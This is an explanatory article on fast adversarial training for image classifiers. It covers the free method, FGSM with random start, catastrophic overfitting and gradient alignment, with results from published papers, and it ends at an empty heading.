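# Fast adversarial training and catastrophic overfitting

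## Adversarial training, its cost, and the free method

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model misclassify it. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have held up against strong attacks. It trains a classifier on adversarial examples made against its current weights, instead of on the original images, so that the classifier learns to label those examples correctly too. Making the examples takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, which long put the method out of reach for most research groups on large datasets.

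In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that the weakness arises because neural networks behave almost linearly. Suppose a linear model multiplies an input of n values by n weights whose average size is a. If every input value moves by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by ε·a·n. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of values, even though each value changes only slightly. A colour image of just 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values.

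The perturbation budget ε is the most an attacker may change any one pixel value. A perturbation δ is allowed if ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of δ. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so researchers usually write the budget as a fraction of 255. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range.

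Most of the experiments use two sets of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and the usual budget is 8/255. ImageNet has over a million larger images in 1,000 classes, and budgets of 2/255 or 4/255 are common. Even at 2/255, a strong attack reduces an undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76% to below 0.1%.

### Training against the worst case

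The standard statement of the problem comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image with correct label y, D for the distribution the images come from, and L for the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The objective differs from ordinary training only in the inner maximum, which makes the trainer look for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has picked the worst allowed perturbation for each image.

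Stochastic gradient descent can handle the outer minimum much as usual. Each step perturbs the images, computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images, and updates the weights. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this gradient gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss if the perturbation is an exact maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training.

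The inner maximum is where the computation goes. It sits inside the expectation, so, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, each image poses its own maximization problem, and solving even one of them exactly is NP-hard. Attacks therefore approximate. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

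$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear around the image. A linear function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so the best perturbation changes every pixel value by the full ε, increasing it where the gradient is positive and decreasing it where the gradient is negative. This solution is exact for logistic regression, but for a deep network it depends on how accurate the linear approximation is.

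Projected gradient descent (PGD) relies on that approximation over shorter distances. PGD-k takes k steps of a smaller size α, computes a fresh gradient at each new point, and clips the result back into the budget every time:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)),\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\big)$$

PGD often starts at a random point inside the budget, and an evaluator can repeat it from several such points. These repeated runs are called restarts. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, although the end points were far apart. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, so a network that resists PGD should resist other such attacks. This evidence is empirical and does not rule out rare,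 much worse perturbations that gradients do not lead to.

FGSM also preceded PGD as a training method. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by including such examples in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way at large budgets had no resistance to PGD, and they trained on PGD examples instead. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven PGD steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly (its clean accuracy) and 45.8% under a PGD-20 attack (its robust accuracy against that attack). This PGD-7 model became the standard for methods that needed less computation to match.

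### Counting the cost in passes

A convenient unit of training compute is the pass, which is one forward and backward run through the network. Ordinary training needs one pass per weight update. PGD-k training needs k + 1, with k passes to build the perturbation and one more to compute the weight gradient at the resulting adversarial example. Training on FGSM examples therefore takes two passes per update, and PGD-7 training takes eight.

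The number of forward-backward passes roughly predicts training time. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report that training a CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes with ordinary training and 5,418 minutes, nearly four days, with PGD-7, just under seven times as long. On ImageNet, ordinary training already requires much more computation, and adversarial training multiplies that larger amount. Shortly before, Xie and colleagues had used 128 GPUs to train a robust ImageNet classifier against a 30-step attack, which took 31 times the computation of ordinary training.

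### The free algorithm

Shafahi and colleagues started from the observation that a single backward pass can produce both the weight gradients needed for training and the image gradient needed for an attack. Backpropagation works from the loss back to the first layer, computing the gradient for each layer's weights on the way. Continuing one step further, to the input image, takes very little extra computation. PGD training never uses both gradients from the same pass. It uses only the image gradient during its k attack steps and only the weight gradients during the final weight update.

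Free adversarial training uses both gradients every time. With N the number of epochs (full sweeps through the training data) that ordinary training would take, τ the learning rate and m a whole number that the trainer picks, the procedure is:

```
δ ← 0
repeat N/m times:
    for each minibatch (x, y):
        repeat m times:
            one pass on x + δ gives g_θ and g_x
            θ ← θ − τ · g_θ
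            δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(g_x), −ε, ε)
```

The perturbation δ starts at zero and has one entry for every pixel value in a minibatch (the small group of images that the network processes together). Each pass runs the perturbed minibatch through the network and computes two gradients: g_θ for the weights, averaged over the minibatch, and g_x for the images. The method then uses g_θ to update the weights so that the loss falls, and g_x to update δ with an FGSM step that raises the loss.

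A single step per image would make a weak attack, so the free method trains on each minibatch m times in a row, which is called minibatch replay. The outer loop runs N/m times instead of N, which keeps the total number of passes and weight updates the same as in ordinary training. Each new minibatch starts with the perturbation δ left over from the previous one instead of resetting it to zero.

PGD training holds the weights fixed while the attack approaches a maximum of the loss, then updates them using only the finished perturbation. The free method updates the weights after every attack step, so each step uses a gradient that is one update out of date. It also trains the network on all the unfinished perturbations. On the first of the m replays, each image carries a perturbation computed for some other image. On the second, the perturbation includes one attack step computed for the right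 image, and only on the last does it include m − 1 steps. With m = 8, that last replay is the nearest equivalent to PGD-7.

The steps are also coarse. Each has size ε, the full budget, whereas Mądry and colleagues used steps a quarter of that size. Because δ starts at zero, moves in steps of ε and stays within the budget, each entry of δ is always −ε, 0 or +ε.

The choice of m trades clean accuracy against robustness. More replays give the attack more steps on each image, so the later updates train on stronger examples. But the total number of forward and backward passes is fixed, so the network goes through the dataset fewer times. At m = 8, a nominal 200 epochs is 25 sweeps through the data. Many consecutive updates on the same few images may also pull the weights towards those images at the expense of the rest. To isolate the effect of replay, Shafahi and colleagues replayed minibatches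 in ordinary training, without perturbations. Clean accuracy changed little at small values of m but fell sharply at large ones. Even at m = 16, it was still higher than after PGD-7 training on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### What the method achieved in 2019

Shafahi and colleagues used a wide residual network and a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies below are against a PGD-20 attack with ten restarts.

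| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.41% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 40.73% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 45.94% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, the free method matched PGD-7 in about a seventh of the time. Its robust accuracy was 0.8 points higher but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower, so calling it better would overstate the result. Five repetitions of the m = 8 run agreed closely, but the PGD-7 figures come from a single model that Mądry's group had published.

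That model could also be improved. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) changed the learning-rate schedule and numerical precision and got 50.69% robust accuracy from PGD-7, on a smaller network and under a stronger attack. The free method with the same changes reached only 46.18%. The 2019 tie was therefore partly due to a weak PGD-7 baseline. It also holds only for moderate perturbation budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the free method's robust accuracy falls to zero at 16/255.

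A defence can look robust because it makes gradients useless to the attacker, even though adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking. Shafahi and colleagues checked for it by raising the attack to 100 steps and also by trying a different loss function, and robust accuracy for m = 8 stayed above 46%. They also plotted the loss around two test images and found it about as smooth as the PGD-7 model's, with the steepest change in the direction that the attack takes. The longer attacks are better evidence than the plots, because two images are a small sample.

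On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, the free method beat PGD-7 training on both measures. With m = 8 it reached 62.13% clean accuracy and 25.88% under PGD-20 in 780 minutes, while PGD-7 reached 59.87% and 22.76% in 5,157 minutes. PGD-2, a faster form of standard training, took 2,053 minutes and kept more clean accuracy (67.94%) but reached only 17.08% under attack. The free method's lead of about three points over PGD-7 under attack is odd, because it approximates the inner maximum more roughly. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024) offers a possible reason. Its experiments suggest that the free method can leave a smaller gap between performance on training data and on test data over a similar number of updates. With a hundred classes and few images in each, that gap could easily matter more than the strength of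 the training attack.

The main target was ImageNet, on which Shafahi and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, in about two days per run on one workstation with four GPUs. At 2/255 and m = 4, the network reached 64.4% clean accuracy and 43.4% accuracy under PGD-100. The paper's abstract reports a lower robust accuracy of 40%, and the project page, the University of Maryland's *Adversarial training for FREE!* (2019), lists an earlier figure of 36%. Replaying more than four times reduced both clean and robust accuracy, which were 58.1% and 40.0% at m = 8.

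At 4/255, Shafahi and colleagues also trained the same network with PGD-2, which was more accurate than the free method. It reached 36.3% accuracy under PGD-100 and 64.1% on clean images, against 31.8% and 60.2% for the free method, but took about 3.5 times as long to train (10,435 minutes against 3,016). They noted that a larger network, ResNet-152, nearly closes the PGD-100 gap when trained with the free method, at 36.0%. But ResNet-152 takes about 2.4 times as long to train as ResNet-50, which uses up most of the time saved, and the resulting classifier is slower.

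In this comparison, the last of the free method's four replays has had three attack steps, one more than PGD-2 ever takes, so the number of steps evidently does not by itself determine how good the training examples are. A likely explanation is that PGD-2 makes every weight update using a finished perturbation made for the right image and the current weights, whereas the free method at m = 4 makes a quarter of its updates using perturbations made for other images.

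That leftover perturbation drew the sharpest criticism at the time. The first reviewer of *Adversarial training for free!* (2019) for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that nothing justified starting a new minibatch from the old one's perturbation, and that no experiment tested the choice separately. The reviewer asked what would happen without it, and whether the procedure might be drifting towards a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the network on many different images. The reviewer also found the attacks in the evaluation rather weak, since most ran without restarts, and asked how to choose m in practice. After the authors replied with explanations and further experiments, the reviewer raised the score from 5 to 7 but still wanted stronger attacks.

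The objection is reasonable because the inner maximum is a separate problem for each image. An old perturbation doesn't help locate a new image's vulnerabilities unless the network has weaknesses that many images share. The method spread anyway and is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it for all its adversarially trained models. Wong and colleagues, who saw "little reason to believe" that one minibatch's perturbation suits the next, compared different starting points in 2020 and used the results to build a faster method.

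## Training with one gradient step from a random start

The faster method is a variant of FGSM training, which most researchers had dismissed by then because the networks it produced resisted FGSM but few other attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet classifier on a version of FGSM that moves each image towards the class the network considers least likely. At a budget of 16/255, the classifier's accuracy under that attack was 73.9%, compared with 29.5% for an ordinarily trained one. When the attack took 20 small steps instead of one large step, accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% without adversarial training.

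Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on plain FGSM examples classified those examples more accurately than unmodified images, although an attack should make images harder to classify. They named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the perturbation is regular enough that a network can learn to recognize the label from it. Mądry and colleagues observed label leaking only at large perturbation budgets. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, and training on FGSM examples works.

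Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why the single step invites this failure. A network can lower its loss on FGSM examples by becoming robust, or by bending its loss surface near each image so that FGSM no longer finds harmful perturbations. In the second case,

$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}},\, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

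and the training loss looks excellent while much worse perturbations remain inside the budget. To test this on the ImageNet classifier from 2016, they moved each image a short random distance before taking the gradient step. The attack's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. The gradient at the image itself was misleading, and the gradient a little way off was much more useful to an attacker.

They called the FGSM version of this attack R+FGSM and also tried training on it. The resulting MNIST network classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of PGD-20 examples. Training with a random start had thus already failed once before Wong and colleagues tried it.

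### The FGSM-RS algorithm

Wong and colleagues had a reason to retry it. The free method's networks resist PGD, even though its attack steps are as coarse as FGSM's. The group guessed that its leftover perturbation helps only because it is not zero, and replaced it with random noise. Later papers call the result FGSM-RS, for random start:

```
for each epoch:
    for each minibatch (x, y):
        δ ← random values, uniform between −ε and ε
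        one pass on x + δ gives g_x
        δ ← clip(δ + 1.25ε · sign(g_x), −ε, ε)
        one pass on x + δ gives g_θ
        θ ← θ − τ · g_θ
```

With two passes per update and no replays, one epoch costs as much as two epochs of ordinary training.

The step is longer than the budget because the random start may put an entry on the wrong side of zero. With a budget of 8/255, the step is 10/255. If the gradient is positive, an entry that starts at −8/255 ends at +2/255, and any entry that starts above −2/255 overshoots and is clipped to +8/255. About 62% of entries therefore end at the edge of the budget. The rest are spread evenly between a quarter of the budget and the whole of it, in the direction of the gradient.

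R+FGSM starts each entry of the perturbation at either −ε/2 or +ε/2. The gradient step then moves it by another ε/2, so it can only finish at −ε, 0 or +ε. To find out whether the start or the step mattered, Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks with every combination of the two, using ε = 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1. The figures are averages over ten random seeds, with standard deviations.

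| Start | Step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.58% ± 36.06 |
| ±0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53% ± 32.48 |
| Uniform in the budget | 0.15 | 72.92% ± 10.40 |
| Uniform in the budget | 0.30 | 86.21% ± 0.75 |

Most of the improvement came from the uniform start, and a longer step helped only in combination with it. The standard deviation for R+FGSM was 36 points, so some runs must have ended up fairly robust and others hardly robust at all. The single 18.0% result from 2017 was weak evidence against random starts in general. The last row uses a step of ε, which is slightly more cautious than the 1.25ε that Wong and colleagues went on to recommend.

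### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments trained PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using one consumer graphics card. Each FGSM run was scheduled for 30 epochs, and the figures are averages over three seeds. Robust accuracy is measured against PGD-50 with ten restarts, a stronger attack than Shafahi and colleagues had used. In the last two rows, the free method and PGD-7 use the same faster training techniques as FGSM.

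| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| FGSM, previous perturbation, step 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.21 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.91 |
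| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.80 |

The NeurIPS reviewer asked about the perturbation that the free method carries over from the previous minibatch. In the second and third rows, starting from that perturbation works, but starting from random noise works slightly better, so the old perturbation seems to contain nothing particularly useful for the new images.

The step size needs care because the best setting is close to ones that fail. In a separate sweep, robust accuracy rose as the step grew from 1/255 to 10/255, but every run with a step above 11/255 ended at 0%. At 16/255, twice the budget ε, each entry of the perturbation ends at −ε or +ε wherever it started.

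### Verification on MNIST and training on ImageNet

When an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed, and networks trained with FGSM had looked robust under weak tests before. Wong and colleagues therefore used mixed-integer linear programming to compute the exact robustness of two small MNIST networks, one trained with FGSM-RS and the other with PGD-40. This method expresses the network as linear constraints, with some variables that can only be 0 or 1. For each image, a solver then either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

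At a budget of 0.1, the solver proved 96.8% of test images safe for the FGSM-RS network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained network. Accuracy under PGD attack was 97.53% and 97.66%, so the attacks missed adversarial examples for fewer than 1% of images. This is the best evidence that single-step training can produce real robustness, but it covers only small networks at a third of their training budget. At the full training budget of 0.3, the computation was too large to finish.

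The original figure at that larger budget was too high. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and ran it on published models. The FGSM-RS network for MNIST scored 82.93% at 0.3, not the reported 88.77%. Most of the additional successful attacks came from Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. The PGD network published by Mądry's group, which had a different architecture, lost only 1.1 points, from 89.62% to 88.50%.

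For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 15 epochs on four graphics cards and compared it with the free method at m = 4. They began with small images and moved to larger ones in two stages, so the early epochs took less compute. They again measured robust accuracy against PGD-50 with ten restarts.

| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
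| 2/255 | FGSM-RS | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.14 |
| 2/255 | Free | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 |
| 4/255 | FGSM-RS | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 |
| 4/255 | Free | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 |

FGSM-RS was over four times as fast as the free method and about equally robust, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower at the smaller budget and 5 points lower at the larger. The time comparison somewhat favours FGSM-RS, because only its runs used half-precision arithmetic (16-bit numbers for most calculations). With half precision, the free method takes 38.76 hours, about 3.2 times as long as FGSM-RS. When the free method also used all the other shortcuts and the same number of passes as FGSM-RS, its robust accuracy at 4/255 fell to 27.81% at best. Wong and colleagues warned that they had not tuned the free method for those shortcuts.

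### What made training faster

The paper's best-known result is a CIFAR-10 classifier with 45% robust accuracy after six minutes of training. To get it, Wong and colleagues looked for the fewest epochs each method needed to reach 45%. The number of passes explains the training times almost exactly. In the table, an epoch-pass is one forward-backward run over the whole training set.

| Training | Epochs | Passes per update | Epoch-passes | Minutes |
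|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 15 | 2 | 30 | 6.34 |
| PGD-7 | 10 | 8 | 80 | 17.49 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 1 | 80 | 17.44 |

One forward and backward pass over the training set took about 13 seconds with each method. PGD-7 needs the fewest epochs, 10, because its training examples are the strongest, but each epoch takes eight passes. The free method uses one pass per update and needs 80 nominal epochs (ten sweeps through the data with eight replays each), so both methods take 80 passes in total. FGSM-RS needs 15 epochs of two passes each, for a total of 30.

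Most of the reduction from days to minutes came from changes other than the single step. PGD-7 itself became about 284 times faster than the original PGD-7 code, which took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. That factor is the product of two reductions. The number of epochs fell from 205 to 10, mainly because of a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a maximum in the first half of training and falls back to zero in the second. The time per epoch fell from 1,456 seconds to 105 because of half-precision arithmetic and a smaller network. Wong and colleagues took these techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast ordinary training. Part of the drop in epochs is due to how they measured it, since nobody had tried to find the shortest run with the original code.

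Replacing seven attack steps with one then cut training time by a further factor of about 2.8. The faster techniques also accounted for most of the saving over the free method, reducing its time from 674 minutes to 17.4, and switching to FGSM-RS reduced that to 6.3. A group that already trains with PGD-7 could get most of the speedup by changing its learning-rate schedule and precision, without weakening the training attack.

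### Comparison with PGD training

Wong and colleagues say that FGSM training with a random start (FGSM-RS) is "as effective as PGD-based training". The evidence supports this for the 2017 PGD-7 model. FGSM-RS reached 46.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the PGD-7 model had scored 45.8% under a weaker attack. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the published models, FGSM-RS scored 43.21%, the PGD-7 model 44.04% and the free method 41.47%.

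The paper's CIFAR-10 table contradicts the stronger reading. On the same network and with the same faster techniques, PGD-7 had 4.6 points higher robust accuracy than FGSM-RS and only 1.4 points lower clean accuracy. It also ran for 40 epochs instead of 30 and used over five times as many passes through the network. The two methods count as equal at the 45% target because both reach it. With a 50% target, the table would still have a training time for PGD-7 but not for any of the FGSM runs.

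The paper includes no PGD-trained ImageNet network for comparison. Shafahi and colleagues had reached 36.3% robust accuracy at 4/255 with PGD-2, about six points more than FGSM-RS, but they used far more computation and evaluated against a somewhat different attack. FGSM-RS is best understood as a way to get most of the robustness of PGD training with much less computation at moderate perturbation sizes.

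### Catastrophic overfitting

Two runs in the CIFAR-10 table finished with no robustness. Wong and colleagues tracked the zero-start run epoch by epoch. The network first became reasonably robust to PGD, but then its robust accuracy fell to 0% within a couple of epochs, while its error rate on FGSM examples dropped. They named this catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks in a model that still resists the single-step attack it trains on. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later recorded a case in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% as accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

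Overfitting normally means that a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. After catastrophic overfitting, PGD attacks succeed even on the training images, because the network has overfitted to the attack used in training. Wong and colleagues suggested that catastrophic overfitting might be why earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed. Someone who tested only the finished network would have seen 0% accuracy against PGD and had no reason to suspect that the network had been robust a few epochs earlier.

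Clean accuracy and accuracy on FGSM examples do not reveal the collapse. The zero-start network finished with 85.18% clean accuracy, higher than the 83.81% of the best FGSM-RS network, and its accuracy on FGSM examples was the highest it had been. Wong and colleagues found that, in addition to a zero start and an overlong step, some learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs make the collapse more likely, so training FGSM-RS for longer to close the gap with PGD-7 is risky. Multi-step training is less prone to the problem but not immune, according to the paper *SORA* (2026).

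Wong and colleagues proposed that catastrophic overfitting occurs because FGSM from a zero start produces perturbations with too little variety. Andriushchenko and Flammarion refuted this hypothesis the same year.

The collapse is easy to detect, even without knowing its cause. At the end of each epoch, the trainer runs a PGD-5 attack, without repeated restarts, on a single minibatch of 128 training images. Robust accuracy on those images falls to zero when the network collapses, so even this small and rather weak test detects it. The check adds less than 1% to the computation in each epoch. If accuracy suddenly drops, the trainer stops and keeps the weights from before the drop. This is called early stopping.

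Early stopping recovers much of the robustness but gives up a lot of clean accuracy:

| Failing run | Clean accuracy, full run | Clean accuracy, stopped early | Robust accuracy, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 70.93% | 40.38% |

Both runs lost about 15 points of clean accuracy and remained 6 to 7 points less robust than a successful FGSM-RS run. A likely reason is that they stopped too early in the cyclic learning rate schedule. Networks usually gain much of their final accuracy as the rate falls towards zero, but judging by their training times, these runs stopped roughly two thirds to three quarters of the way through, when the rate was still more than half its maximum.

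FGSM-RS can also suffer catastrophic overfitting. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained it three times on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs each and kept the most robust checkpoint from each run. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 43.09% with a standard deviation of 5.33 points, compared with 50.49% and 0.15 points for PGD training with the same weight averaging. They interpreted the large spread as a sign of catastrophic overfitting and sensitivity to the random seed. The failure becomes certain at larger perturbation budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that, with the recommended step of 1.25ε, FGSM-RS works up to 9/255, but its robust accuracy falls to 0% at 10/255.

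## Why robustness collapses within one epoch

Wong and colleagues attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. Two of their CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, one that started from a zero perturbation and one that used a step size of 2ε. Both trained only on the corners of the perturbation budget, where every pixel value changes by exactly ε. They concluded that the network "overfits to a restricted threat model", learning to resist only the few kinds of perturbation it meets in training.

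Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether training only on corners of the ℓ∞ ball causes the collapse by using a stronger attack to choose the corners. They ran PGD-10 during training and then moved every entry of the final perturbation to −ε or +ε. Five CIFAR-10 networks trained this way at ε = 8/255 averaged 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training and 0% for FGSM. Training only on corners therefore doesn't harm robustness if the attack finds corners where the loss is high.

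Varied perturbations are not sufficient to prevent collapse either. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, 2021) modified FGSM-RS to compute the gradient at one random point but take the step from another. The perturbations were as varied as before, yet training still collapsed, and it collapsed earlier when the two points had less in common.

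### The length of the perturbation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. Length here means the Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For an image with d pixel values, a corner of the budget has length ε√d, the greatest length allowed. Their Lemma 1 bounds the average length for FGSM-RS with a step α between 0 and 2ε:

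$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

The derivation starts with one entry whose gradient is positive. The entry begins at a random value η between −ε and ε and ends at the smaller of η + α and ε. Averaging the square of the end value over all η gives the expression under the second root. A negative gradient gives the same result, and all d entries contribute equally. The result is an inequality because an average length cannot exceed the root of the average squared length. The calculation treats the gradient's sign as independent of η, which is reasonable when one pixel value has little effect on its own gradient.

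With the recommended step of 1.25ε, 62.5% of the perturbation's entries end at the edge of the budget, and the squares of the rest average 0.4375ε². The average square over all entries is 0.625ε² + 0.375 × 0.4375ε² ≈ 0.789ε², so the perturbation's length is about 0.89ε√d. At a budget of 8/255, this is about the same length as changing every pixel value by 7/255. A step of 2ε, which is 16/255 at this budget, restores the full length ε√d, which fits the collapse that Wong and colleagues saw at that step size.

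Length matters because FGSM assumes that the loss is linear. For a smooth loss, the leading error in that assumption grows with the square of the distance, so a slightly shorter perturbation in the same direction is noticeably safer. If this is the whole benefit of a random start, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the two on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with early stopping and five seeds per method:

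| Training | Typical change per pixel value | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 8/255 | 36.35% ± 1.74 |
| FGSM, step 7/255 | 7/255 | 45.35% ± 0.48 |
| FGSM-RS, step 10/255 | about 7/255 | 45.60% ± 0.19 |

Plain FGSM with the shorter step matches FGSM-RS without any randomness, but the two differ after longer training. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs without early stopping, plain FGSM finished with almost no robustness at steps of 6/255 (0.11%) and 7/255 (0.03%). It stayed robust only at steps of 5/255 or less. FGSM-RS with a step of 8/255 also stayed robust, even though its perturbations, by Lemma 1, are about 6.5/255 per pixel value, larger than those in the failed 6/255 run.

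They also stretched FGSM-RS perturbations to the full length of FGSM ones. At 8/255, training remained stable if the original step was at most 0.75ε. With smaller steps, the perturbation points more towards the random start and less along the gradient's sign, so direction matters as well as length. When they left FGSM-RS perturbations unclipped, with a step of ε, the largest budget without collapse rose from 8/255 to 11/255, even though the perturbations became longer than FGSM's. *Make Some Noise* (2022) develops a similar method, N-FGSM, which can draw its noise from a range wider than the budget and treats that noise as data augmentation.

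### Local linearity and gradient alignment

FGSM is certain to find the worst perturbation only if the loss is locally linear, meaning that the gradient is the same everywhere within the perturbation budget. If the gradient changes direction along the way, the step can produce a harmless perturbation. The length of the perturbation affects how much a given curvature matters, but the curvature can also change during training.

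To track it, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is a random perturbation within the budget. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, as they do if the loss is locally linear. When it is near 0, the gradients are almost at right angles, and the gradient at the image does not reliably predict how the loss changes nearby.

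In an experiment that trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM before the collapse, so the single step was nearly as good as the longer attack. Around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, just as accuracy under PGD dropped to zero and accuracy under FGSM doubled. The FGSM and PGD perturbations also stopped pointing in similar directions.

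Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that, after a collapse, FGSM perturbations fooled the network most often when shrunk to about 20% of their full length. For many images, the network gives the right label at the original image and at the end of the full step, but a wrong label in between. FGSM training uses only the end point, so the training loss doesn't reflect the errors in between, which helps explain why the network hardly ever recovers by itself.

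Networks also start out close to linear, so FGSM training works at first, and collapse can happen only after training has destroyed this near-linearity. The ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85 before training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that, for a randomly initialized network with one convolutional layer, alignment is at least 0.5 for any perturbation budget in the limit of many filters and image patches.

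### A collapse in a network with four filters

To study the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four 3 × 3 filters at a perturbation budget of 10/255. Its robustness collapsed around epoch 6 in the same way as the deep network's, so the collapse requires neither depth nor a huge number of weights.

One of the four filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies pixel-level noise. Its weights kept growing after the collapse, unlike those of the other three. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

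The mechanism depends on the ReLU activation, which keeps positive filter outputs and replaces negative ones with zero. A patch of the image contributes to the input gradient only if it is active, meaning the filter's output there is positive. In a network with one filter and equal output weights, the alignment for an image is the number of patches active both with and without noise, divided by the square root of the product of the number active without noise and the number active with it. Suppose 4 patches are active on the original image, 49 on the noisy one, and 2 on both. The alignment is then 2/√(4 × 49), or about 0.14. The Laplace filter behaved similarly. Its outputs were mostly negative on the original image, but a little noise made nearly half of them positive. In deep networks, the researchers could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

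On ImageNet, even plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 and 4/255, and alignment declined gradually. At 6/255, FGSM-RS lost its alignment and robustness after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not. Perturbation length cannot explain this reversal of the CIFAR-10 result, because the random start should have made FGSM-RS the safer method. The reversal may be due to chance, since each result comes from a single run; repeating ImageNet training over several seeds would have taken too much compute. Of the two runs at 6/255, however, alignment fell only in the one that collapsed, which is consistent with the local linearity explanation.

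### Why the network becomes non-linear

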